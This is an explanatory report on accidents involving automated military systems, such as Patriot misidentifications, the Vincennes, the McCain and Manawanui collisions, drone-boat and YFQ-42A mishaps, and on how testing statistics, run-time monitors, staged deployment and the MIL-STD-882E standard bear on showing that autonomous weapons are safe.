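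A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, called the Patriot's overall performance a "substantial success" but found that IFF had performed poorly. The Army had already seen this in training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. According to Ding, operational tests had also shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training.

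According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should play a larger role in choosing targets. A larger role would have helped in the Tornado case only if the operators had also had more time or information. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have overridden the computer often enough to make much difference. The military later improved the software and displays.

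Failing to fire can also cause deaths. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's clock had lost precision after running for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew about the timing error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. The missile killed many more people than the two mistaken Patriot shots in 2003, so it is understandable that the Army taught crews to engage early.

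### A runaway gun and a ship on autopilot

In October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. The South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, though early news reports had speculated about a computer fault, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon attacking its own side. If the inquiry was right, the accident shows that a powered gun needs a reliable way to stop it, but provides no evidence about how machines choose targets.

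The New Zealand survey ship HMNZS Manawanui sank in October 2024 even though its autopilot worked properly. The ship was mapping the seabed near a reef off Samoa. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the voyage recorder:

| Time on 5 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340°, towards the reef, with the crew steering by hand |
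| 18:13:08 | The ship is back on autopilot by about this time |
| 18:14:47 | The officer in charge tries to turn right, but the thrusters hold the old heading |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters to push backwards |
| 18:17:00 | The thrusters are on full power but still pushing forwards |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
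| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain full control |

The ship had been doing about 6 knots, and the added power made it hit the reef much faster than it otherwise would have. The correct first response to a thruster that seems to have failed is to switch to manual steering, which would also have solved the real problem. The officer had more than three minutes to do this. An alarm from the electronic chart system sounded during that time, but nobody on the recording commented on it.

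All 75 people on board survived. The ship caught fire after they left and sank the next day. The Court found that human errors were the direct cause and identified 12 contributing factors. The officer supervising the bridge had not completed all the thruster training, and neither the supervisor nor the captain held the qualification required for that ship. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45. The electronic chart system contained no navigation plan for the survey, and the Court found no evidence that the navy had ever cleared the ship for survey work.

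According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025), the navy had already updated its emergency procedures and some of its risk tools when it published the report. The recommendations listed there cover risk management, training, procedures and lifesaving equipment, among other subjects, but not the design of the steering controls. Retraining may well be the quickest remedy, but a clearer warning that the autopilot was overriding the officer's commands could have helped even an untrained crew.

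### Drone boats and a drone fighter

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an autonomous boat made by Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat, made by BlackSea Technologies, hit it at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

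A source told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The problems included poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies, according to the Reuters report, which Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). In the towing accident, a person sent "an inadvertent command", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California*. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, without publicly explaining why.

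The anonymous account of the causes is plausible, because problems often arise when software from different companies has to work together. But the public evidence doesn't establish whether the moving BlackSea boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but planned a bad path, or was following a person's command, and each of these would need a different remedy.

The cause of the YFQ-42A drone fighter's crash in April 2026, an autopilot fault, is clearer. Its manufacturer's standard autopilot, which flies slow drones that don't manoeuvre hard, had logged 9.3 million hours over close to 700,000 flights. The YFQ-42A used a new one designed for sharp turns, which had flown only about 43 times, according to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A fighter's autopilot has to keep every command within what the airframe can take, and those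 limits change with speed, so an error about the aircraft's weight or balance is dangerous. Millions of hours on the older autopilot provided little protection against such an error in the new software.

The error was not in the software that will make tactical decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing that "AI pilot" separately, and that it directs the software that does the basic flying. The crash therefore provides no evidence about how well the AI pilot makes decisions, but the AI pilot still depends on the autopilot to keep the aircraft in the air.

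The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the accident together, changed the software and resumed flights on 21 May, 45 days after the crash. Many of the Osprey's known hazards, by contrast, have gone unresolved for years, though software is often easier to change than a gearbox. The Air Force argues that it is better to take such risks in testing than in operations. But the change corrects only the error that investigators found, and the new autopilot may contain others.

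### Are these accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways that operators can't easily foresee or understand. Tight coupling means that a fault spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene.

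According to Ding, tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because nobody has time to discuss what to do, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise. An organisation can't fully provide both, so accidents are "normal", meaning that the system's design makes them unavoidable, even if they are rare.

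The ghost tracks over Iraq fit Perrow's theory well. A single Patriot radar would not have produced the false missile, so a test of one battery could easily have missed it, and the crews had very little time to work out what they were seeing. An earlier example is a 1979 false alarm, when training data helped cause US warning computers to report that a major Soviet nuclear attack was under way.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. They studied US aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations. In these organisations, senior people defer to whoever knows most about a problem, and crews study their failures. Control is centralised in routine work but can pass to people on the spot in an emergency. On this view, the Patriot crews needed better training, and the Manawanui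 needed a crew who knew the ship.

Both theories are hard to prove wrong. Perrow's doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so ten years without one don't refute it. Supporters of the high-reliability view can explain any accident by saying that the organisation was not highly reliable. The practical disagreement is about how much risk good management can remove. Perrow's view would mean that commanders should keep some weapons simple, slow them down or do without them, while the high-reliability view would mean that they can keep those weapons and invest in the crews.

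### Errors built in years earlier

Ding thinks both theories start too late. By the time a crew gets a weapon, contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect its safety. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, then engineers design, build and test in sequence. The people who will use the system try it near the end, when changes to its basic design are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, leaves hazards undiscovered and makes known ones hard to fix.

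Ding contrasts the three explanations roughly as follows:

| | Normal accidents | High reliability | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions matter most | Armed forces operating the system | Armed forces operating the system | Contractors and procurement officials |
| When they make them | During design and in operation | After the system enters service | Up to decades before the accident |
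| Typical trigger | An unforeseen interaction between parts | A mistake that operators fail to contain | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |

Ding tests this explanation on the Patriot and three other cases. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, because the ship's crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

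The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out themselves during a battle by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for adding this information in the mid-1970s and ended up shouting at his boss about it. RCA sent its software specification to the Navy for review, and the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours.

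Another possible explanation for the error is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, sailors who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the US aircraft, which was descending. This coincidence fits Perrow's theory, but Ding points out that the designers could have added an alert for changed track numbers.

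The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017 after its crew became confused about who was steering. About an hour before the collision, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let sailors at different stations take control. They lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the ship turned sharply into the tanker's path. Civil investigators found that the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely and that the watch was acutely fatigued. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and the Navy decided to add physical throttles.

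The McCain's captain had become used to the backup mode, partly because some of the automated functions were hard to understand. The backup mode lacked built-in safeguards, so bypassing the normal mode made the ship more dangerous. This differs from the cases high-reliability researchers often praise, in which experienced operators bypass a procedure to keep a system safe.

In the case that went well, the US Air Force planned flights for the August 2021 evacuation of Kabul with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The software had trouble as the number of flights rose sharply. Engineers worked with liaison officers who could talk to the users, and made several corrections within 12 hours. The military directed 2,627 flights in all. Ding concedes that this was a single mission. An error could have left a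 plane without a tanker to refuel it, but was unlikely to lead anyone to shoot down an aircraft by mistake.

Ding cites government auditors who recorded that Aegis tests were unrealistic and that crews could guess where and when the mock threats would appear. The auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, months before the Vincennes fired, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers.

It is harder to show that the waterfall process made accidents more likely. If nine in ten military software projects used it, about nine in ten software accidents would involve it even if it made no difference to safety. Many Aegis ships had software that contractors built in the same way, and never shot down an airliner. A proper test would compare accident rates across many waterfall and non-waterfall projects with similar jobs. Ding has three bad outcomes from one method and a good outcome from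 the other, which was used for a much less dangerous task.

### How much a case can prove

The well-documented loss of the Tornado is enough to show that a computer's misclassification can kill someone even when a human makes the decision to fire. It can't show how often this happens, or whether people working without the computer would have shot down fewer aircraft.

A single case cannot show how important each cause was. The Manawanui's Court of Inquiry defined a direct cause as one without which the accident would not have happened. In the Tornado's case, a working transponder would have prevented the shot, and narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would probably have prevented it too. Each is a full cause, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into, say, 60 per cent machine and 40 per cent crew. The Manawanui Court decided against looking for a single root cause because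 that would have encouraged it to focus on one or two factors and neglect how they interacted.

The investigators' position also affects what they find. Military operators usually staff the inquiries and, according to Ding, tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The official report on the Vincennes has 153 pages and mentions the captain more than 70 times, but it never mentions RCA. After the 2003 shootdowns, the psychologist John Hawley led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot operators, which grew to cover 20 years of the system's development. In *Patriot Wars*, he describes the causes of the shootdowns as a mix of human and machine failures.

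Famous cases are a biased sample in other ways too, because writers choose them when many people died, the machine was new or a good report exists. Ding deliberately picked accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the rival theories, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the sample still contains only accidents. Nobody writes a case study of a Patriot crew that doubted the symbol on the screen, waited twenty seconds and saw it change back to a friendly jet. Without such cases, we can't work out how often waiting helps or how often it lets a real missile through.

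Some accidents may never become public at all. Outsiders learned of the collision between the drone boats because Reuters obtained the videos.

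## How much testing it takes to show that a system is safe

Investigations explain single accidents after they happen, but a commander deciding whether to send out an autonomous aircraft needs to know beforehand how often it is likely to crash. Testers can estimate this by flying the aircraft a great deal and counting crashes, but a safe aircraft will have few or no crashes during testing. The square-root rule doesn't work for a count of zero, so testers who see no crashes need a different calculation.

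### The rule of three

Suppose an aircraft has an unknown but constant accident rate of λ per flight hour, and accidents happen independently. Its chance of flying n hours without one is:

P(no accident in n hours) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

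Under the rule of three, testers who see no accidents in n hours can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per hour, because at any higher rate at least 95 per cent of tests that long would include an accident. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

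Showing a rate below 1 per 100,000 hours, slightly better than crewed US military aircraft managed in 2020, therefore takes about 300,000 accident-free hours. The whole Reaper fleet reached that many flight hours only in its twelfth year, and it had accidents on the way. Each accident makes the test longer:

| Accidents during the test | Hours to show fewer than 1 per 100,000 | Hours to show fewer than 1 per million |
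|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 474,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 630,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |

(These figures assume that testers fix the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 300,000 hours and extend to 474,000 after an accident, they get two chances to pass, and the real confidence falls to about 92 per cent.)

Many aircraft that meet the safety requirement would also fail the test. An aircraft with half the permitted accident rate has a 22 per cent chance of flying 300,000 hours without an accident. One with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one time in four.

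Early in a programme, the rule gives very weak assurance. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had flown about 43 times when the aircraft crashed. Forty-three flights without a crash would have shown only that the risk was below about 7 per cent per flight.

### Software that must almost never fail

Airliners have to meet a much stricter standard, often stated as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this requirement as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

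By the rule of three, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take an average of 10 billion hours of testing, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

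Testers normally correct the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in one program. Its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

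The reason is that common faults show up first, and the ones that remain are rarer and rarer. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 in the test's time units. In data from some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

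Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and to choose the output by majority vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Voting still helps, but nobody can calculate how much without observing the very rare joint failures.

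These results don't rule out testing a military aircraft against today's accident rates. On Butler and Finelli's scale, one failure per 100,000 hours is only "moderate reliability", which testing can show if the fleet is large enough. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from the system's own faults. Ashmore (2014) concludes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

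An aircraft's accident rate covers every cause, including engine failures. If the whole aircraft is allowed one accident per 100,000 hours and designers allot a tenth of that to the decision-making software, the software can cause at most one per million hours. Showing that it meets this target takes 3 million accident-free hours, more than all the Reaper flight hours recorded through fiscal 2021.

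### What driverless cars have managed

Cars offer a useful comparison because they cover so much distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as US drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to travel that far.

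By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is slightly less than the shortest distance on Kalra and Paddock's list, although their calculation requires that there be no deaths. At 25 miles per hour, driving that far would take nearly 11 million hours, about four times the Reaper's recorded flight hours.

Testing can show a difference in safety much sooner for less severe crashes. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Waymo therefore had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's own analysis, over more than 270 million miles, found 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious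 injury or worse.

Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not collect this much evidence before putting the cars on public roads. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers. Its record is strong evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on the roads they use. Quartz (2026) reports that these are all urban roads the company had already mapped, whereas an army may have to fight in places it has not mapped.

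### Updates, unfamiliar places and an enemy

Test hours count fully only for the software version in use at the time. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly 500 hours a year needs six years to reach 300,000 hours. If engineers update the software every three months, each version flies only 12,500 hours, and a record with no accidents shows only that that version's accident rate is below 24 per 100,000 hours.

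Throwing away all the earlier hours after a small correction would be too strict, but nobody knows how many to keep. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction can do unlimited damage to reliability. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next correction is as likely to make them worse as better. *Autonomous System V&V* (verification and validation), a set of slides by the safety engineer Chizek on testing autonomous vehicles and aircraft, warns that updates to a learning algorithm may invalidate earlier tests. A drone that learned from every mission would fly the next one with untested software.

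Test hours are also weaker evidence when a system is used somewhere new. Suppose a drone flies 300,000 hours without an accident, but its satellite navigation is jammed for only 3,000 of them. For a war in which the enemy jams it half the time, the test record would establish only that the accident rate is below about 50 per 100,000 hours, because nearly all the test hours were flown without jamming. Adding more of those hours would barely lower that limit. Testers could concentrate on jamming instead, but only if they predicted that it would be the problem.

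Test statistics are even weaker evidence of safety when a system faces an enemy. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides the conditions around a machine into those that follow their own pattern, such as the weather, and those that respond to the machine. For example, a drone's navigation might fail only when its satellite signals contain a particular combination of errors, which occurs naturally once in 10 million hours. Testers will almost certainly never see it, but an enemy who discovers it could broadcast signals with those errors every day.

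Random testing estimates how often faults appear on their own. Finding out what an enemy could do requires a team that deliberately searches for weaknesses, but this search doesn't produce a failure rate. Even if the team finds nothing after a month, a better-funded enemy might still find something in a year.

### Simulation

Simulated tests can run day and night, and a simulated crash hurts no one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. But doubts then shift from the length of the test to the test equipment, including the "oracle", which decides whether each simulated result was correct.

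The real accident rate is the rate from causes that the simulator includes plus the rate from causes that it leaves out. Even a billion simulated hours give no information about the second rate. A simulation of a single Patriot battery, for example, would have left out the ghost tracks seen over Iraq. It would still take 300,000 accident-free flight hours to show, by flight alone, that the omitted causes produce fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours.

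Engineers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with the results of real test flights. Accurate predictions justify confidence in the simulator under ordinary conditions, where there are plenty of flights to compare, but they are weaker evidence that it is accurate in the rare conditions that matter most.

Simulation is more useful for decisions that a system makes rarely and that a computer can replay quickly. Butler and Finelli found that very high reliability can be tested in a system that receives inputs rarely enough. If it receives one a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the million-year test would take 1.3 years. They didn't think this would help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. It might help with a drone's decisions to fire. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated engagements without choosing a wrong target would put the error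 rate below 1 in 1,000, if the simulations resemble real engagements.

### Counting what engineers already know

The rule of three treats every new aircraft as a complete mystery. Engineers usually know something about a design before it flies, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to include that knowledge. It starts with a prior belief about the accident rate and revises it as test results come in. In a simple version of the model in Littlewood and Strigini, prior knowledge is worth b accident-free hours. After t more hours without an accident:

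chance of flying another s hours without an accident = (b + t) ÷ (b + t + s)

Prior knowledge can be counted as b accident-free hours. If there is none, b is zero, and t accident-free hours give an even chance of another t hours without an accident. The 95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate is 3 ÷ (b + t). A force whose prior knowledge is worth 200,000 hours therefore needs only 100,000 accident-free flying hours to show a rate below 1 per 100,000 hours.

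The prior belief is hard to justify. Suppose a buyer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. Prior belief then has to count for as much as 999,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the test itself hardly matters. Experience with similar products could justify some of that belief, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A good development method isn't enough evidence either. If a method with no earlier record has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it will succeed again is only 11 in 12.

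General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours when the YFQ-42A crashed using a new one. Crediting the new autopilot with 1 per cent of those hours would have implied a rate below about 3 crashes per 100,000 hours. Even 1 per cent was probably too much credit.

Doubt about an expert's judgement can also weaken a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a weapon picks the wrong target in no more than 1 engagement in 10,000. A cautious buyer would assume that, in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the weapon always picks the wrong target. The overall chance of error is then about 1 in 100, a hundred times the claimed figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study conservative claims of this kind in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* because they regard such uncertainty as unavoidable. A buyer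 who wants a lower figure needs stronger grounds for the expert's confidence, because a lower claimed error rate, held with the same confidence, would still leave the overall chance at about 1 in 100.

### Proving parts of the system

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including ones that would take centuries of testing to find. Engineers might prove, for example, that a drone never releases a weapon unless two separate modules agree, or that its autopilot never commands a turn too sharp for the airframe.

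But a proof applies to a description of the machine and its surroundings. A proof about the YFQ-42A's turns would not have saved it if the proof assumed the wrong weight and centre of gravity. Proofs can also contain errors, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce them. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

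Proving that a whole autonomous system is safe is much harder. He and his colleagues explain that the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the complexity of the surroundings, and that the usual shortcuts are so cautious that they may reject safe behaviour. As far as they knew, nobody had proved that a driverless car would never crash on real roads.

He and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, which they call provable probabilistic safety. Engineers would prove that the overall chance of failure is below a stated threshold, then improve the system and lower the threshold. Some rare failures could remain as long as their combined probability stayed below the threshold. For the proof, engineers would describe the system's surroundings as a probability distribution and draw samples from it.

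This looks promising for a delivery robot in one city, because engineers can observe the streets and update the distribution. Engineers have no comparable distribution for a war before it starts. For conditions that respond to the machine, He and colleagues suggest assuming a reasonable worst case, within limits set by expert knowledge, laws and regulations. An enemy may well break those laws and regulations, so the worst case would have to be much worse than on a road. Their paper is a research plan and can't yet be used to certify a drone.

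### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can use a simpler program to stop complex software when it goes wrong, instead of proving that the complex software is always right. This monitor checks the complex controller's commands while the system is running and, if it detects danger, switches control to a basic backup, which might only be able to fly home. Chizek calls this run-time assurance. The monitor and backup need rigorous checking, but they are small enough to make that realistic.

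This arrangement can shorten testing enormously. Suppose the controller does something dangerous at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one danger in 1,000. Together they allow at most one accident per million hours. Showing that directly would take 3 million accident-free hours. Testing the parts could take 3,000 hours of flying without a dangerous command and 3,000 staged dangers that the monitor catches every time. (The combined result holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, because either of the two 95 per cent limits could be wrong.)

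The calculation assumes that the staged dangers resemble those the controller actually creates. If the controller and the monitor rely on the same faulty height sensor, the monitor will miss the dangers it is there to catch. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise making safety monitors as independent of the main system as possible. They also cite draft British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

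A monitor works best when danger is easy to define and there is a safe alternative. It can check whether a drone is about to leave its permitted area or fly into the ground, and then turn it around. Target selection is harder to monitor. A monitor can't detect that the controller has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher unless it can recognise a bus, which is the complex software's job. Holding fire isn't always safe either, as shown by a Patriot battery's failure to stop a missile at Dhahran. A simple monitor could still enforce cruder limits, such as no firing outside a marked area or after a set time.

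### Releasing a system in stages

If testing can't show in advance that a system is safe, a force can start with limited use and learn from it. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for driverless cars and regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in. Chizek similarly suggests introducing autonomy step by step.

By the rule of three, the accident rate after t accident-free hours is probably below 3 ÷ t, so the next t hours should bring no more than about three accidents on average, whether t is 1,000 or 100,000. A force can therefore double its total flying hours after each accident-free stage without increasing the number of accidents it has to be ready for. Starting from 1,000 hours, it would pass 300,000 on the ninth doubling.

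It makes sense to begin where accidents do the least harm, for example with unarmed drones over the open sea. But conditions over a town are different, so hours flown over water are weaker evidence of safety there. Some of the test hours therefore have to be built up again at each step towards more dangerous use. A force also has to keep to the limits set for each step, which is hard if a war starts while it is still expanding use.

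Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in their 2011 article that some systems might enter service under looser requirements at first. They thought officials should openly treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and not claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

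## Safety standards and how they are applied to autonomous military systems

Armed forces have their engineers follow a safety standard, and rarely wait for 300,000 accident-free hours before fielding a machine. The standard is a set of rules for finding hazards, reducing them and deciding who may accept the risk that remains. The main US standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It applies to systems from trucks to missiles, but only its definitions and general requirements, about 15 pages, are mandatory in every contract that cites it.

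### From a hazard to a signature

Engineers start by listing hazards. They examine the system's hardware, software, operators and connections to other equipment, as well as accident records from similar systems. They record each hazard in a log that both the contractor and the government can read. The programme office keeps the log up to date for as long as the system is in service.

The engineers then rate how bad the resulting accident could be. "Catastrophic" includes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes a permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. An injury that makes someone miss a day of work is "marginal", and a milder one is "negligible". These categories don't match the accident classes. If a $4 million drone crashes in an empty desert, the crash is a Class A accident, but the hazard that caused it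 is rated only "critical".

They also rate how likely the accident is over the life of one machine. The standard defines the probability levels in words, such as "unlikely, but possible", and an appendix offers optional figures. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability over one machine's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
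| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The next step is to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the methods by how well they work. The best is to choose a design that removes the hazard. If that isn't feasible, engineers change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe, then add safety devices, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could kill someone. The team must then verify by analysis, inspection or testing that its measures are in place and work.

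An official must sign to accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. The executive in charge of a group of programmes must accept a serious risk, and the service's top acquisition official must accept a high one. A representative of the users must also agree to serious and high risks. If accidents later show that a risk is greater than the engineers thought, an official has to accept it again.

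The standard sets no upper limit on risk. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further reduction, so a system can comply fully and still be very dangerous. This flexibility makes sense for weapons, because rejecting a flawed vehicle may leave soldiers doing a more dangerous job on foot.

### An armed robot among soldiers

Suppose an army develops a one-tonne tracked robot that drives itself around a large base, carrying ammunition and a machine gun. Soldiers walk on the same roads, and one hazard is that the robot's software fails to detect a person in its path. This failure could kill someone, so the hazard is classed as catastrophic.

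The figures in this example are invented. Each robot will run for 5,000 hours. Trials and data from similar vehicles suggest that the first design would kill someone about once in 20,000 hours, or 0.25 deaths per robot. Fencing off the roads would eliminate the hazard, but the soldiers need to use them, so the team limits the robot to walking pace near people, which should prevent four in five of the deaths. The team also adds a separate laser scanner that cuts power to the tracks when something is close and works 99 times in 100. It then fits a flashing light and trains soldiers to keep their distance, which halves the remaining risk.

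| Design | Expected deaths per robot | Expected deaths, 200 robots | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 0.25 | 50 | Frequent | High |
| With speed limit | 0.05 | 10 | Probable | High |
| With scanner as well | 0.0005 | 0.1 | Remote | Serious |
| With light and training as well | 0.00025 | 0.05 | Remote | Serious |

Most of the improvement depends on the scanner, so the team has to verify it carefully. By the rule of three, 300 staged trials without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than one time in 100. The trials need to include dust, darkness and people lying on the ground, or the result won't apply to those conditions.

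The executive in charge of the programme group must now decide whether to accept a serious risk. The "remote" category covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so the accident would have to become another 250 times rarer for the rating to fall to medium. A hazard that could kill someone never rates as low, however unlikely the accident is.

The robot could also kill people through a brake failure, a battery fire or an electrical fault that fires the gun. If it had 30 hazards like the one above, the total would be 0.0075 expected deaths per robot, or 1.5 for the fleet. Each hazard would be rated a serious risk, but a single hazard as likely as all 30 together would be rated high. The mandatory steps have officials accept the risk of each hazard separately, so anyone in charge may not have to accept the total.

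### How much the software controls

Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails from past failures of similar brakes. The standard rules this out for software, because each program is specific to its job and nobody can base its chance of failure on historical data. Engineers rate how much control the software has instead, and combine that with the severity of the possible accident. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work:

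| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody and nothing can reliably detect a failure and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete each command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
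| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

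Without the scanner, the robot's driving software belongs in the autonomous category, since nobody could stop the tracks in time. Adding the scanner moves the software to the semi-autonomous category, but the index stays at 1 because the accident could kill someone, so the software still needs the full set of analyses.

"Autonomous" here describes whether anything can intervene in time to prevent an accident, and has little to do with choosing targets. An engine controller in a crewed jet can be in the top category if its failure would destroy the aircraft before the pilot could react. A drone that selects its own targets could be in the semi-autonomous category if an independent mechanism had time to block an unsafe shot.

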